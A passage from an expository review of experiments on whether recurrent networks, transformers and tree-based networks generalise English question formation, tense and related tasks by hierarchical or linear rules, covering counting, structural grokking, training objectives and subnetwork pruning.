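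The question results alone are not enough to show that the GRU with location-based attention has a hierarchical bias. A network can pick the right auxiliary for reasons unrelated to syntax in general, such as which short word sequences are common in its training set. The adjusted linear rule from the debate about children, "move the first auxiliary that does not directly follow *who*", would also pick the right auxiliary in many of the test sentences.

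McCoy and colleagues added the tense task to check whether the results on questions reflected a bias towards hierarchy or an accident of the question data. A bias should appear in any task where the data leave the choice open, whereas an accident would have no reason to recur. No sequential network scored above 4% on the tense task. The GRU that had scored 78% on questions and the SRN that had scored 64% both scored 0%. The networks produced the right verb, in either its singular or plural form, at least 87% of the time, so the errors were in number rather than the result of general confusion.

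The two tasks aren't perfectly matched, because the question data contain indirect evidence from agreement, in copied sentences such as "my walrus by the yaks does read". The tense data can't include equivalent sentences, because they would decide between the rules. Since agreement had raised the scores in the 2018 experiment, some of the GRU's success on questions may come from this evidence. That would explain part of the gap between the tasks, but it wouldn't support the idea that the GRU itself favours hierarchy.

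McCoy and colleagues concluded that none of the sequential designs has a general hierarchical bias, but did not settle why two of them preferred the main clause's auxiliary. The only network they tested that followed the hierarchical rule on both tasks had the correct syntax tree of each sentence built into its computation.

### Counting words

The gap between 5% and 78% with the same attention is surprising because people often treat LSTMs and GRUs as interchangeable. McCoy and colleagues proposed an explanation based on counting.

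The starting point is a difference that Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav (2018), in *On the Practical Computational Power of Finite Precision RNNs for Language Recognition*, identified in how the two units update their memory. An LSTM has separate gates for the old cell state ($f_t$) and the new material $g_t$ ($i_t$), and it adds the two results. If both gates and the new material are close to 1, an entry of the cell state goes up by about one with every word: 1, 2, 3, 4. Nothing limits how high it can go. The GRU has a single gate $z_t$ that does both jobs:

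$$h_t = z_t \odot h_{t-1} + (1 - z_t) \odot \tilde{h}_t$$

The two weights add up to 1, so the new state is a weighted average of the old state and the new material $\tilde{h}_t$. The new material lies between −1 and 1, so the state stays in that range too. If $z_t$ is one half and the new material is close to 1, an entry takes values of about 0.5, 0.75 and 0.875, and successive values are soon too close to tell apart.

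Weiss and colleagues checked that training finds these solutions. They trained small networks to recognise strings with some number of *a*s followed by the same number of *b*s, up to 100 of each. The LSTM worked well up to 256 of each, and its cell state went up and down like a counter. The GRU made mistakes within the training range, accepting strings with one *b* too many once there were more than 38 *a*s.

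LSTMs can learn to count when the task requires it, and Kharitonov and Chaabouni (2020), in *What they do when in doubt*, found that they also tend to count when it doesn't. They trained each network on a single example, with 40 *a*s as input and 40 *b*s as output, which fits both "produce as many *b*s as there are *a*s" and "always produce 40 *b*s". On inputs of other lengths, all 100 LSTMs without attention and 99 of the 100 with it produced exactly as many *b*s as there were *a*s, while the transformers always produced 40. When the training example had only ten letters, however, no LSTM generalised perfectly by counting.

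McCoy and colleagues infer that a network that counts easily should learn linear rules more easily. Counting the words read so far amounts to tracking each word's position, and linear rules are based on position.

To test this, they bounded the LSTM's cell state by dividing each gate by the sum of the two:

$$c_t = \frac{f_t}{f_t + i_t} \odot c_{t-1} + \frac{i_t}{f_t + i_t} \odot g_t$$

In the modified LSTM, the weights on the previous state and the new input add up to 1, as in the GRU. The modified GRU has a separate input gate, so its state can grow without limit. The standard and modified versions of both networks used location-based attention.

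| Unit | Memory | Ordinary test | First-word accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM | unbounded (standard) | 98% | 5% |
| LSTM | bounded | 98% | 43% |
| GRU | bounded (standard) | 77% | 78% |
| GRU | unbounded | 99% | 54% |

Both changes had the predicted effect. The LSTM result is easier to interpret because the LSTM's accuracy on the ordinary test stayed the same, while the modified GRU also improved greatly at the task overall.

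Bounding can't be the whole explanation, and McCoy and colleagues call it only one factor. The bounded LSTM still chose the first auxiliary more often than not. The standard GRU is bounded regardless of attention, yet it scored 1% without attention and 17% with content-based attention. The linear rule also depends less on counting than it seems to. These sentences are short, and Weiss and colleagues grant that a GRU can learn to count within the range it was trained on. A network could even follow "move the first auxiliary" without counting, by storing the first auxiliary it reads and ignoring the rest.

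### Differences between seeds and the effect of deciding examples

First-word accuracy for the SRN with content-based attention ranged from 17% to 90% across 100 networks that differed only in their seeds. In the 2018 experiment, McCoy and colleagues found one nearly perfect LSTM with attention in a group that mostly chose the first auxiliary. Anyone who trained only one network of either design could therefore have reached almost any conclusion. The learning rate and hidden state size also changed which rule a network tended to follow, but McCoy and colleagues couldn't find a pattern in these effects.

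A score near zero might also mean that a network cannot follow the hierarchical rule. McCoy and colleagues checked this by adding examples that fit only one of the two rules and training 100 GRUs without attention on each version of the data. Whichever rule the examples supported, the networks reached 100% first-word accuracy on questions and 91% main-verb accuracy on tense.

The same design had scored 1% and 4% after training on ambiguous examples, so those scores reflect an inductive bias rather than a limit on what the network can learn. The control doesn't show how many disambiguating examples a network needs, and McCoy and colleagues ran it on only one of their nine sequential designs.

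McCoy and colleagues found similar evidence for the LSTMs in their 2018 study. They trained simple classifiers to read facts about the sentence from the encoder's final hidden state. Even when an LSTM nearly always moved the first auxiliary instead of the main clause's, a classifier could identify the main clause's auxiliary with high accuracy, so that information had reached the decoder.

### Transformers on four tasks

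Transformers have no recurrent memory, so the counting account does not directly apply to them. Petty and Frank trained three-layer transformers on four tasks and compared them with single-layer LSTMs and GRUs, with and without attention. They used ten seeds for each design, and they too stopped training early when a network was no longer improving.

On questions, the transformers had the lowest median first-word accuracy of all the designs, 0.03%, with almost no variation between seeds. Changing the learning rate made no difference. Among the recurrent networks, the best result Petty and Frank single out was 32.9%, for a GRU with one form of content-based attention. On tense, the transformers followed the linear rule, like all the other designs.

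The third task was to negate a sentence by putting "not" before the main verb. In training, "The bird will sing because the cat will swim" became "The bird will not sing because the cat will swim", which fits both "negate the main verb" and "negate the first verb". Petty and Frank then tested the networks on sentences that began with the "because" clause. The right answer is "Because the cat will swim the bird will not sing", but networks of every design overwhelmingly negated "swim". Their scores were near zero even when Petty and Frank scored only the position of "not".

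In the fourth task, the networks translated sentences into a simple logical notation. "Alice sees Bob" becomes SEE(ALICE, BOB). The difficulty comes from reflexive pronouns such as "himself", which have no fixed translation. In "The boy by the king sees himself", the pronoun refers to the boy, the subject, although the king is the nearest noun before it. Training included subjects with a phrase like "by the king", and it included reflexives, but never both in one sentence. There were three answers of interest:

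| Translation of "sees himself" | Subject of "sees" | Meaning of "himself" | Compatible with training? |
|---|---|---|---|
| SEE(BOY, BOY) | the boy | the subject | yes |
| SEE(BOY, KING) | the boy | the nearest noun | yes |
| SEE(KING, KING) | the nearest noun | the nearest noun | no |

The transformers and GRUs overwhelmingly gave the second answer. They correctly took the boy as the subject of "sees", as they had learned to do from sentences like "The boy by the king sees Alice", but they linked "himself" in the same sentence to the nearest noun. So their linear answers didn't come from a failure to find the subject. They used word order to interpret "himself" when the training data allowed either rule.

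LSTMs without attention gave the most hierarchical answers on reflexives, with a median of 65.8%. In McCoy and colleagues' experiments, the LSTM without attention had scored 2% on questions and 4% on tense. This is the second case, after the GRU on questions, of a network that looks hierarchical on one task and linear on others. The design that looks hierarchical changes with the task, which is hard to reconcile with a general hierarchical bias in any of them.

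The transformers were the most accurate of the designs on the ordinary tests. Petty and Frank inferred that large transformers succeed on syntactic benchmarks mainly because of their huge training sets rather than a helpful bias in the architecture.

### English with a different word order

All of these experiments use tiny artificial grammars. In *Studying the Inductive Biases of RNNs with Synthetic Variations of Natural Languages*, Ravfogel, Goldberg and Linzen (2019) instead rearranged real newspaper sentences with hand-checked syntax trees. With the verb last, for example, "The man eats the apples" becomes "The man the apples eats". They removed one verb from each sentence and trained an LSTM to predict from the words on both sides of the gap whether the verb's subject and object were singular or plural.

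The network's accuracy depended on word order. It identified the subject's number correctly in 95.4% of cases with subject-verb-object order, 90.6% with subject-object-verb and 89.5% with verb-object-subject. In the last two orders, the object stands between the subject and the verb, where it often acts as an attractor. When Ravfogel and colleagues added suffixes that marked each noun as subject or object, accuracy on verb-object-subject sentences rose to 98.9%. The unusual order had caused errors mainly because it made the subject hard to identify.

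These networks had still trained on sentences with objects, so they had direct evidence about which noun was the subject. In a further experiment, Ravfogel and colleagues removed every sentence with a direct object from the training data. What remained fitted two rules. The subject could be the first of the verb's arguments, or it could be the argument nearest to the verb, since each verb now had only one. They then tested the networks on three kinds of sentence:

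| Test sentences | Subject-object-verb | Verb-object-subject |
|---|---|---|
| Object with a different number from the subject | 60.3% | 48.3% |
| Object with the same number | 92.8% | 94.0% |
| No object, but another attractor ("The gap between winners and losers will grow") | 79.2% | 83.1% |

Accuracy fell sharply only when mistaking the object for the subject would give the verb the wrong number. Ravfogel and colleagues call this strong evidence for a recency bias, a tendency to link the verb to the most recent candidate subject.

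But the bias is weaker here than in the tense task. A network that always chose the nearest argument would score close to 0% on the first row, not 48% or 60%. One likely reason is that sentences such as the one about winners and losers remained in the training data because they have no object. They are direct evidence against always agreeing with the nearest noun. The networks learned fairly well to skip nouns inside a modifier of the subject, but they had no evidence on whether to skip an object, and often chose the nearer noun in that case.

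### How far the conclusions reached

One result from the same period suggested the opposite. In the study that tested counting, Kharitonov and Chaabouni also trained networks on four strings such as "aaaabaaaa", with the middle letter as the answer. A network could learn to give either the middle letter or the fifth letter. They treat the middle-letter rule as hierarchical because the string is nested around that letter. The two rules differ on "aabaa", which has *b* in the middle and *a* in fifth place. In the tests, 69% of the transformers and 30% of the LSTMs with attention gave the middle letter for every string, and no network of either type gave the fifth letter for every string.

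Kharitonov and Chaabouni believe that the disagreement with McCoy and colleagues comes from dropout, which sets a random share of a network's internal values to zero during training so that the network can't rely too much on any one of them. They used 50% dropout, while McCoy and colleagues used 10%. When Kharitonov and Chaabouni lowered theirs, their networks shifted towards the linear rule. They did not test the higher rate on English questions, so this explanation remains a guess for the language experiments. It is also debatable how hierarchical the middle-letter rule is, since "halfway along the string" is a position too. Still, the result suggests that a network's preference depends on both its architecture and how it was trained.

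By 2021, the experiments supported the conclusion that standard recurrent networks and transformers, when trained in a particular way on ambiguous data, had no general bias towards hierarchical rules and often had a strong bias towards linear ones. McCoy and colleagues went further, suggesting that human-like generalisation from text alone may need syntactic structure in the architecture, and Petty and Frank titled their paper *Transformers Generalize Linearly*. Both claims are about architectures, but the evidence also depended on how the networks were trained. Training stopped soon after the networks had learned the sentence types in their training data. The networks were also shallow, with at most three layers in Petty and Frank's experiments. All of the question and tense results came from sequence-to-sequence training, in which the loss covers only the output sentence.

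All three choices later turned out to matter. In *Bearing Syntactic Fruit with Stack-Augmented Neural Networks*, for instance, DuSell and Cotterell (2025) trained an ordinary five-layer transformer as a language model, so the loss covered the statement as well as the question. It preferred the main clause's auxiliary as the first word, whereas Petty and Frank's transformers had almost never chosen it. Both the depth and the objective had changed, so this comparison doesn't show which was responsible. The reversal was also incomplete, because the same transformer gave the complete question predicted by the linear rule a higher probability than the correct one, and on a version of the tense task it still made the verb agree with the nearest noun.

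## Longer training and next-word prediction

Petty and Frank stopped training each transformer soon after it had mastered the sentence types in its training data. In *Grokking of Hierarchical Structure in Vanilla Transformers* (2023), Murty, Sharma and colleagues trained past this point. Using McCoy and colleagues' question and tense data, they trained for 300,000 steps of eight examples each, which is 24 passes through the training set. McCoy's recurrent networks could stop after one and a half passes. Murty's group trained transformer language models with 2, 4, 6, 8 and 10 layers, using ten seeds for each depth.

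### Structural grokking

At the best depth, accuracy on the ordinary test was nearly perfect early in training, but accuracy on the generalisation set kept rising long afterwards. At the point where earlier studies would have stopped, average first-word accuracy on questions was below 40% and average main-verb accuracy on tense was below 50%. By the end of training, these averages had risen to nearly 90% and nearly 80% respectively, and several seeds were close to 100%. The same delay appeared on a task where the network had to close nested brackets in patterns absent from its training data.

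Murty and colleagues call this structural grokking. Power and colleagues introduced the word "grokking" in 2022 for networks that began to solve new examples of small algorithmic problems long after they had fitted the training examples perfectly. The two cases are only partly alike. Power's networks at first failed on new examples of the familiar kind, so they had only memorised the training examples. Murty's transformers soon handled new sentences of the familiar kinds, and their training loss levelled off at around step 10,000, before they had finished a single pass through the data. They seem to have learned one rule that works on the familiar sentences and later moved to another that works equally well on them. The change is not visible in the training loss, which ended at about the same level for models of every depth, although they generalised very differently.

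To compare depths, Murty's group counted the seeds whose generalisation score rose above 80% at some point. Most seeds passed 80% at medium depths, but few or none did in the shallowest and deepest networks. The group gives this as another reason for the earlier failures, since Petty and Frank used at most three layers. The count is generous because it would include a run that passed 80% and then fell back.

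The choice of seeds also inflates the result. Yedetore and Kim (2024), in *Semantic Training Signals Promote Hierarchical Syntactic Generalization in Transformers*, repeated the question experiment with ten seeds. After 300,000 steps, some networks followed the hierarchical rule perfectly, while others only slightly preferred it. To explain why their results differ from those in Murty's paper, they point to Murty's public results file, which includes a few seeds that the paper left out and that consistently follow the linear rule. Structural grokking does happen, but the average is probably below the reported figure of nearly 90%.

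### Measuring how tree-like a computation is

Murty's group also wanted to know what distinguishes the networks that generalise. They used a measure they had introduced a year earlier in *Characterizing Intrinsic Compositionality in Transformers with Tree Projections* (Murty, Sharma and colleagues, 2022). The measure is based on the fact that any computation that builds a sentence bottom-up along a tree works out the vector for a phrase from only the words in that phrase, so the rest of the sentence cannot affect it.

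For example, in the sentence "my walrus who doesn't sing does move", the method adds up the vectors that the transformer computes for "my walrus who doesn't sing" when it processes the whole sentence. It then recomputes the sum while blocking attention to "does move". In practice, the blocking starts only after a certain layer, because this gives better trees. If the two sums are close, the transformer treats "my walrus who doesn't sing" as a unit. "Sing does" should give a larger difference, since the two words belong to different clauses.

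The method repeats this for every run of neighbouring words, and adds up the distances for all the groups in a candidate tree $T$ of the sentence $S$:

$$\mathrm{SCI}(S,T) = \sum_{p \in T} d(v_p^S, \tilde{v}_p)$$

Here $v_p^S$ is the vector of word group $p$ in the context of the sentence, $\tilde{v}_p$ is its vector with the context blocked, and $d$ is the distance between them. SCI stands for span contextual invariance. A parsing algorithm searches for the tree $\hat{T}$ with the smallest total. The tree-structuredness score compares that total with the average for random trees, over all sentences in a dataset $D$:

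$$t_{\text{score}} = \frac{1}{|D|} \sum_{S \in D} \left( \mathbb{E}_T[\mathrm{SCI}(S,T)] - \mathrm{SCI}(S,\hat{T}) \right)$$

Without the comparison with random trees, a network that ignored context altogether would look perfectly tree-like, because its distances would be small for every grouping. The method doesn't need correct syntax trees to compute the score, and it doesn't train an extra network.

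The 2023 study compared this tree-structuredness score with two properties that earlier work had linked to grokking or to the emergence of linguistic structure. One is the weight norm, the overall size of a network's weights. The other is attention sparsity, which is high when each attention average concentrates on a few words. Both properties rose during training at every depth and were highest in the shallowest networks, which never generalised hierarchically. Tree-structuredness was highest at the depth at which networks generalised best, for both the question and tense tasks.

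This is a correlation across very few cases, since the comparison for each task covers only the shallowest network, the best one and the deepest one that succeeded with at least one seed. Pushing a network towards tree-like computation during training is a better test of cause and effect. Nandi, Manning and Murty (2024) propose an added training term based on this idea in *Injecting Syntactic Sub-Networks in Transformer Language Models with Tree Regularization*.

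Murty's group also found that the recovered trees moved closer to the correct syntax in all the networks, including those that never generalised hierarchically. A network can therefore group words in roughly the right way and still move the wrong auxiliary. In 2018, McCoy and colleagues had found a similar gap between what their LSTMs encoded and how they behaved.

### Five training objectives

Murty's transformers differed from Petty and Frank's in training time, depth and objective, but Murty's 2023 paper attributes the difference in results to only the first two. Training time cannot explain the whole difference, because Murty's transformers already scored about 34% on questions when their scores on the ordinary test first levelled off, while Petty and Frank's median was 0.03%. DuSell and Cotterell estimated the 34% figure from the published results.

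Ahuja and colleagues isolated the objective. The statement about the walrus and the dogs, the marker that requests a question, the question itself and the punctuation make a text $s$ of 21 words and symbols. A language model's loss covers all of them:

$$-\log p(s) = -\sum_{i=1}^{21} \log p(s_i \mid s_1, \ldots, s_{i-1})$$

Sequence-to-sequence training keeps only the terms from 12 to 21, which belong to the question. Ahuja's group compared five objectives:

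| Objective | What the network receives | What the loss covers |
|---|---|---|
| Language modelling | statement and question as one text | every word of both |
| Prefix language modelling | statement and question as one text | the question |
| Sequence-to-sequence | statement in an encoder, question in a decoder | the question |
| Classification | the statement | one label, the auxiliary that should open the question |
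| Cloze completion | both sentences, with gaps in the question wherever an auxiliary could be | the gaps |

They tried these on five tasks: English questions, English tense, German questions, passives and simple agreement. In the passive task, "the zebra upon the yak confused your orangutans" should become a sentence that starts with "your orangutans", but a linear rule that moves the second noun would start it with "the yak". In simple agreement, the network has to rank "swims" above "swim" after "my zebra by the yaks". Two of the 25 combinations were impractical. The rest used five seeds each and, for most tasks, the same 300,000 training steps as Murty's group.

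Nearly every combination reached close to 100% on the ordinary test, but only language modelling scored well on the generalisation sets of all five tasks. Language modelling averaged close to 100% on German questions, passives and simple agreement, and about 75% on English questions and tense. On each task, some of its seeds reached 100%. No seed reached 100% with the other objectives, except with prefix language modelling on passives and sequence-to-sequence training on tense.

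Ahuja and colleagues tested whether changing the network size would improve results on English questions for the other training objectives. They tried up to 16 layers, 32 attention heads per layer and vectors of up to 1,024 numbers. None of these networks matched the 76% average of language modelling. The closest was a 12-layer network trained with prefix language modelling, which averaged 60% and reached 100% on three of its five seeds. On German questions and passives, some networks trained with prefix language modelling did as well as language models.

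These prefix networks process the text in the same order as a language model and differ only in what the loss covers. So a loss on the statement makes the hierarchical rule more likely, but a network can also learn the rule without that loss. The results for sequence-to-sequence training are harder to attribute to the loss alone, because those networks also had a separate encoder and decoder.

The objective mattered for a recurrent network too. Ahuja's group found that two-layer GRUs trained on English questions generalised hierarchically as language models but not with sequence-to-sequence training. This weakens the earlier conclusion about recurrent networks, since McCoy and colleagues had used only sequence-to-sequence training. However, the result covers only one design and one task, and DuSell and Cotterell's recurrent language models performed worse. Their simple recurrent network produced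 the right output for less than half of the ordinary test, and their LSTM for less than 1%, so their first-word scores are weak evidence for either rule.

### The first noun again

Sequence-to-sequence training did almost as well as language modelling on tense. This is surprising because every sequential design in the earlier experiments had followed the linear rule on this task. Ahuja and colleagues doubt that the network learned the hierarchical rule. In McCoy's tense data, the first noun is always the subject of the main verb, so the rule "agree with the first noun" always gives the right main verb.

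Two findings support their doubt. The sequence-to-sequence network's tree-structuredness stayed low throughout training, while the language model's kept rising. They also trained simple classifiers to predict each word's grammatical category, such as "singular noun", from the final layer. The classifiers were right 99% of the time for the language model and 50% for the sequence-to-sequence network. Neither finding shows which rule the network used.

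The simple agreement task can show whether a model has learned only to agree verbs with the first noun, provided every verb is scored, including those in relative clauses. A model that always followed this rule would then score only 33%. Ahuja's language models scored well above that, so at least on this task they had learned more than the first-noun rule. Murty's tense results measure only main-verb accuracy, so those networks may have learned just the first-noun rule, though the fact that they became more tree-structured is evidence against this.

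### Agreement as a clue

Ahuja and colleagues suggest that predicting the words of the statement helps a network form questions because phrase structure is more useful for modelling whole sentences than a separate linear rule for each dependency. They test this idea by comparing grammars. Yedetore and Kim propose more specifically that the clue is agreement between the subject and the auxiliary.

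They removed all plural nouns and plural auxiliaries from the question data, so the only auxiliaries left were "does" and "doesn't". The training questions still fit both rules, but the form of the auxiliary no longer depended on the subject. Eight of ten language models then moved the first auxiliary every time from step 50,000 onwards. The other two ended at 43% and 67%. When the data included agreement, long training had usually led to the hierarchical rule.

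The difference between next-word prediction and sequence-to-sequence training may arise partly because only the language model's loss depends directly on using the indirect evidence of hierarchical structure that both sets of training data contain. In "my walrus by the yaks does read", for example, a language model has to predict "does" from the words before it, which it can only do reliably by keeping track of "walrus". A sequence-to-sequence network receives the whole statement as input, so it can copy "does" into the output.

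Another experiment by Ahuja's group fits this account. When the group removed the copying examples from the English question data, the language models generalised much less well. Those examples contain all the centre-embedded statements, and so all the cases in which an auxiliary agrees with its subject across a relative clause. But removing them also makes the test sentences unfamiliar, and the group prefers that explanation.

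Agreement cannot be the full explanation. In the tense data, all the nouns in a training sentence have the same number, so no sentence shows a verb agreeing across an attractor. Language models still averaged about 75% on the tense data, and removing the copying examples made little difference. Removing plurals also makes the question data less varied, which could itself affect the results. Still, for English questions, much of what looked like a bias of the transformer or its objective depends on indirect evidence in the training sentences. Indirect evidence also seems to help on a larger scale. Yang and colleagues find that transformers trained on only 10 million words score above chance on constructions for which their training text had no direct evidence.

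### Adding meaning

Children hear sentences in situations that help them work out what the sentences mean, while the networks described so far receive only words. Yedetore and Kim tested whether meaning would make a difference. They kept the copying and question examples and added a third task, translating each statement into a logical formula. "The newts who do fly don't see the yak" becomes

$$\neg\,\text{See}(\iota x.\,\text{Newt}(x) \wedge \text{Fly}(x),\ \iota y.\,\text{Yak}(y))$$

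The symbol $\iota x$ means "the $x$ such that", and $\neg$ means "not". The formulas represent singular and plural the same way, so they add no information about agreement.

Yedetore and Kim's first experiment followed Petty and Frank's design, with three-layer transformers, sequence-to-sequence training and early stopping. Averaged over ten runs, the transformers chose the main clause's auxiliary in 5% of test questions without the formulas and 60% with them. Even with the formulas, the complete question was rarely correct.

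The effect was larger in networks trained for 300,000 steps. Language models trained with formulas moved to the hierarchical rule much earlier and varied much less between seeds. Sequence-to-sequence networks stayed below 50% without formulas, even late in training, but mostly stayed above 75% with them after the first 10,000 steps. Networks can therefore generalise hierarchically without next-word prediction, even on English questions, if the training data give a strong enough clue.

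The formulas might reveal the correct first word of the question. In the example above, "not" comes first in the formula because "don't" belongs to the main clause, and the correct question also begins with "don't". Yedetore and Kim therefore made versions without negation, in which the auxiliaries differed in tense ("do" and "did") and the formula marked the main clause's tense either near the beginning or at the end. The formulas helped models learn the hierarchical rule in both versions. Without formulas, four of ten language models preferred the hierarchical rule on these data and six preferred the linear one.

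They then replaced the translation task with others to find out which part of it helps:

| Extra task | Language models | Sequence-to-sequence networks |
|---|---|---|
| Translate the statement into a formula | hierarchical, early and consistently | mostly hierarchical |
| Copy the formula | no benefit | no benefit |
| Put brackets around the main clause's auxiliary | hierarchical, early and consistently | linear |
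| Put brackets around the main verb | no benefit | linear |
| Put brackets around every constituent | often hierarchical, but very variable | linear |

Copying formulas did not help, so structured output is not enough by itself, and the network has to relate the formula to the sentence. Yedetore and Kim conclude that the benefit probably comes from having to identify the main clause's auxiliary. Training language models to produce the complete syntax tree helped them less than training them to mark one word.

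Their explanation fits the language models better than the sequence-to-sequence networks. Those networks kept the linear rule when the auxiliary was marked but moved to the hierarchical rule with translation, so translation must have supplied something other than the marking. The experiment is also a limited model of how children learn, because the networks receive a complete and correct formula for every statement. Yedetore and Kim describe this as an upper bound on what a child could work out from context.

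### Two subnetworks in one network

None of these experiments explains why language models take so long to change rules. Ahuja and colleagues looked for the two rules inside a network by pruning it, which means removing some of its parts. The parts here were attention heads, the units within each layer that each compute their own weighted average over the words. Their network had six layers of eight heads, 48 in all. The procedure was as follows:

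1. Take a copy of the network from some point in training and freeze its weights.
2. Attach an adjustable gate to the output of each head.
3. Train only the gates on a chosen set of examples, with a penalty for every gate that stays open.
4. After 10,000 steps, each gate is fully open or fully closed. A closed gate sets the head's output to zero.

Ahuja's group pruned the same network in three ways, starting from a copy saved at step 15,000, when it scored 30% on the generalisation set. The heads that remain after pruning form a subnetwork with the original weights. For questions, the loss during pruning covered only the first auxiliary.

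| Examples used to train the gates | Generalisation score afterwards |
|---|---|
| None (the full network) | 30% |
| The ambiguous training data | 23% |
| 100 examples from the generalisation set | 100% |
| The training data, while raising the loss on 100 generalisation examples | 0% |

Pruning on the training data removed about 80% of the heads and changed the network's behaviour only slightly. The other two procedures produced subnetworks with opposite behaviour from the same weights. One of these subnetworks scored 0% on the generalisation test and 100% on the ordinary test, exactly as the linear rule predicts.

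Ahuja's group repeated this with copies of the network saved every 1,000 steps. They could first extract a linear subnetwork at around step 6,000 and a hierarchical one at around step 9,000, when the full network still scored only 5%. They could extract both for most of the remaining training, even as the full network moved towards the hierarchical rule. Structural grokking is apparently slow because the parts that the hierarchical rule needs take a long time to control the output, not because they take a long time to form. The group leaves open why gaining control takes so long.

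### Finding a rule or selecting for it

The pruning procedure that yields 100% accuracy uses the same kind of examples as the test. The 48 gates allow about 280 trillion subnetworks, and the task only requires choosing between two auxiliaries. Some combination of heads might therefore give the right answers even if the network had never used those heads together to implement a rule.

As a control, Ahuja and colleagues tried all three pruning procedures on networks with random weights. All three failed, so pruning alone cannot create either behaviour. For another control, they trained networks on the usual 100,000 examples plus 10,000 that fit only the hierarchical rule. These networks generalised perfectly within a few thousand steps, and the researchers could not extract a linear subnetwork from them, even after trying 128 settings of the pruning procedure. When the added examples fit only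 the linear rule, they could not extract a hierarchical subnetwork.

These controls show that the result depends on what the network has learned, and that training on ambiguous data gives it what it needs to implement either rule. They don't confirm the description by Ahuja's group of two complete rules running side by side and competing, because the heads that pruning selects might do something different when the other heads are active. A more direct test would be to remove the hierarchical subnetwork's heads from the full network and see whether it switches to the linear rule.

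The subnetwork's 100% score on the generalisation set also doesn't by itself show which rule it follows. In "my walrus who doesn't sing does move", moving the last auxiliary gives the same question as moving the main clause's auxiliary. The two rules give different questions only when the object has a relative clause, so the generalisation score has to be read together with accuracy on the ordinary test.

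Networks with 4 or 16 heads per layer gave the same pattern as those with 8. With one head per layer, pruning on average found neither subnetwork, although the full network scored about 70% on the generalisation set, compared with 60% for the network with four heads per layer. Ahuja and colleagues leave this unexplained, but suggest that separate subnetworks may need enough heads to form. A simpler possibility is that pruning has too few subnetworks to choose from. Six layers with one head each have six gates and only 64 possible subnetworks, so the weights could contain a rule that pruning whole heads cannot isolate. If so, pruning succeeds in larger networks partly because it has far more combinations to search.

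### Results from 2025 and 2026

DuSell and Cotterell's 2025 experiments only partly replicate Murty's, because DuSell and Cotterell stopped training early. They let training continue for up to 240,000 examples without improvement on held-out data and used the best saved copy of the network. Over five runs, their ordinary transformer gave the main clause's auxiliary an average probability of 65% as the first word of the question, with large differences between runs. That is roughly twice the score of Murty's networks at the point of early stopping, but the two figures aren't strictly comparable, because Murty's group scored only the most probable output and used a different stopping criterion.

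When trained on next-word prediction, the same transformer also preferred the hierarchical rule on German questions and passives without prolonged training, but on tense it followed the linear rule 85% of the time.

Murty's group used an optimiser with weight decay, which pulls weights towards zero and which Power and colleagues had found speeds up grokking. DuSell and Cotterell also found that weight decay generally weakened hierarchical generalisation. The effect may depend on the amount of weight decay. In *Grokking Is Conditional and Fragile* (2026), a study of networks with about 12,000 parameters on tasks unrelated to language, weight decay made grokking more common up to a point and less common beyond it. Three effects that looked clear in single runs of that study disappeared with more random seeds.

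Every result on English questions in this line of work varies with the random seed. In *Sometimes I am a Tree*, Qin, Saphra and Alvarez-Melis (2024) connect this variation to the mix of sentences in the training data. Five or ten runs are enough to show that language models can learn the hierarchical rule from ambiguous data, but give only a rough idea of how often this happens.

A larger gap is that the results from Murty, Ahuja, and Yedetore and Kim on English questions after 300,000 steps are all first-word scores, which don't show how often those networks would get the whole question right. DuSell and Cotterell's transformer gave the complete correct question an average probability of 0.5%, against 11% for the complete question that the linear rule predicts. In German, it usually began with the right word but almost never produced the whole question correctly.

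## Networks with syntactic structure built in

Transformers trained for a long time as language models often learn the hierarchical rule for English questions, but the outcome varies across seeds and tasks. Building syntactic structure into the architecture might make hierarchical generalisation more reliable. McCoy and colleagues tested this in their 2020 study. As with their nine sequential designs, they trained 100 networks of each kind on the same ambiguous data.

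### Combining words along a tree

A sequential encoder reads a sentence from left to right. The tree-based encoder in this study follows the sentence's syntax tree instead. It starts from the word vectors and combines two neighbouring units at a time into a vector for the phrase they form:

$$h_{\text{phrase}} = f(h_{\text{left}}, h_{\text{right}})$$

Here $f$ is a variant of the GRU update. In "my walrus who doesn't sing does move", the encoder combines "does" and "move" into one phrase, builds "my walrus who doesn't sing" separately, and joins the two near the end. The main clause's auxiliary, "does", is therefore a few steps from the final vector however long the subject is, while "doesn't" is deep inside the subject.

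The tree-based decoder works in the opposite direction. It turns the sentence vector into two vectors, one for each branch of the output's tree, and keeps splitting until it reaches single words. Neither the encoder nor the decoder uses attention.

The network with a tree-based encoder and decoder had a median first-word accuracy of 99% on questions and a main-verb accuracy of 94% on tense. It also got 69% of the complete questions in the generalisation set right, while every other design in the study was close to zero. A tree-based encoder with a sequential decoder mostly followed the linear rule, scoring 13%. A sequential encoder with a tree-based decoder scored 90%, but this is weak evidence of a hierarchical preference because the network never got a whole sentence right on the ordinary test.

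When the training data fit only the linear rule, the network learned that rule, so the tree does not force the network to learn the hierarchical one.

### Structure in the computation and in the input

Unlike the sequential networks, the successful network computed along a tree and received the correct tree for every sentence. McCoy and colleagues ran two controls to separate the effects of these differences.

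In one, they kept the tree-based network but replaced the correct trees with uniformly right-branching ones, which pair each word with everything after it:

```
(my (walrus (who (doesn't (sing (does move))))))
```

In the other, they marked the correct trees with brackets in a sequential GRU's input and target output. They also tested the ON-LSTM, a modified LSTM that receives no trees but is meant to build its own. The entries in its cell state have a fixed order, and an entry can never change more than those before it. Later entries should therefore keep information about large phrases while earlier ones change with each word.

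| Network | Trees it receives | Questions, first-word accuracy | Tense, main-verb accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sequential GRU | none | 1% | 4% |
| Sequential GRU | correct, as brackets in the text | 35% | 0% |
| ON-LSTM | none | 5% | 5% |
| Tree-based GRU | uniformly right-branching | 5% | 7% |
| Tree-based GRU | correct | 99% | 94% |

The brackets helped with questions, but not enough to make the hierarchical rule the preferred one, and they did not help with tense. One likely reason is that a sequential network has to learn what the brackets mean before it can use them, and training never requires this for choosing an auxiliary, because the first one is always correct. The ON-LSTM did well on the ordinary tests, so its low scores reflect a preference for the linear rule. McCoy and colleagues point to later work by Dyer and colleagues, who found that ON-LSTMs recover sentence structure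 little better than standard LSTMs.

McCoy and colleagues conclude that the correct structure has to govern the computation itself. One objection is that correct parses give the learner much of the answer. A learner of English has to work out that "who doesn't sing" belongs with "my walrus", which is a large part of the task, but the parses gave the tree-based network this information. Its decoder also follows the tree of the correct question, in which the relative clause has a place for an auxiliary and the main clause has a place only for its verb. This makes it harder to leave a copy of the moved auxiliary behind, and probably accounts for some of the 69% on complete questions. The objection applies less to the tense result, since "swims" and "swim" fit the same tree.

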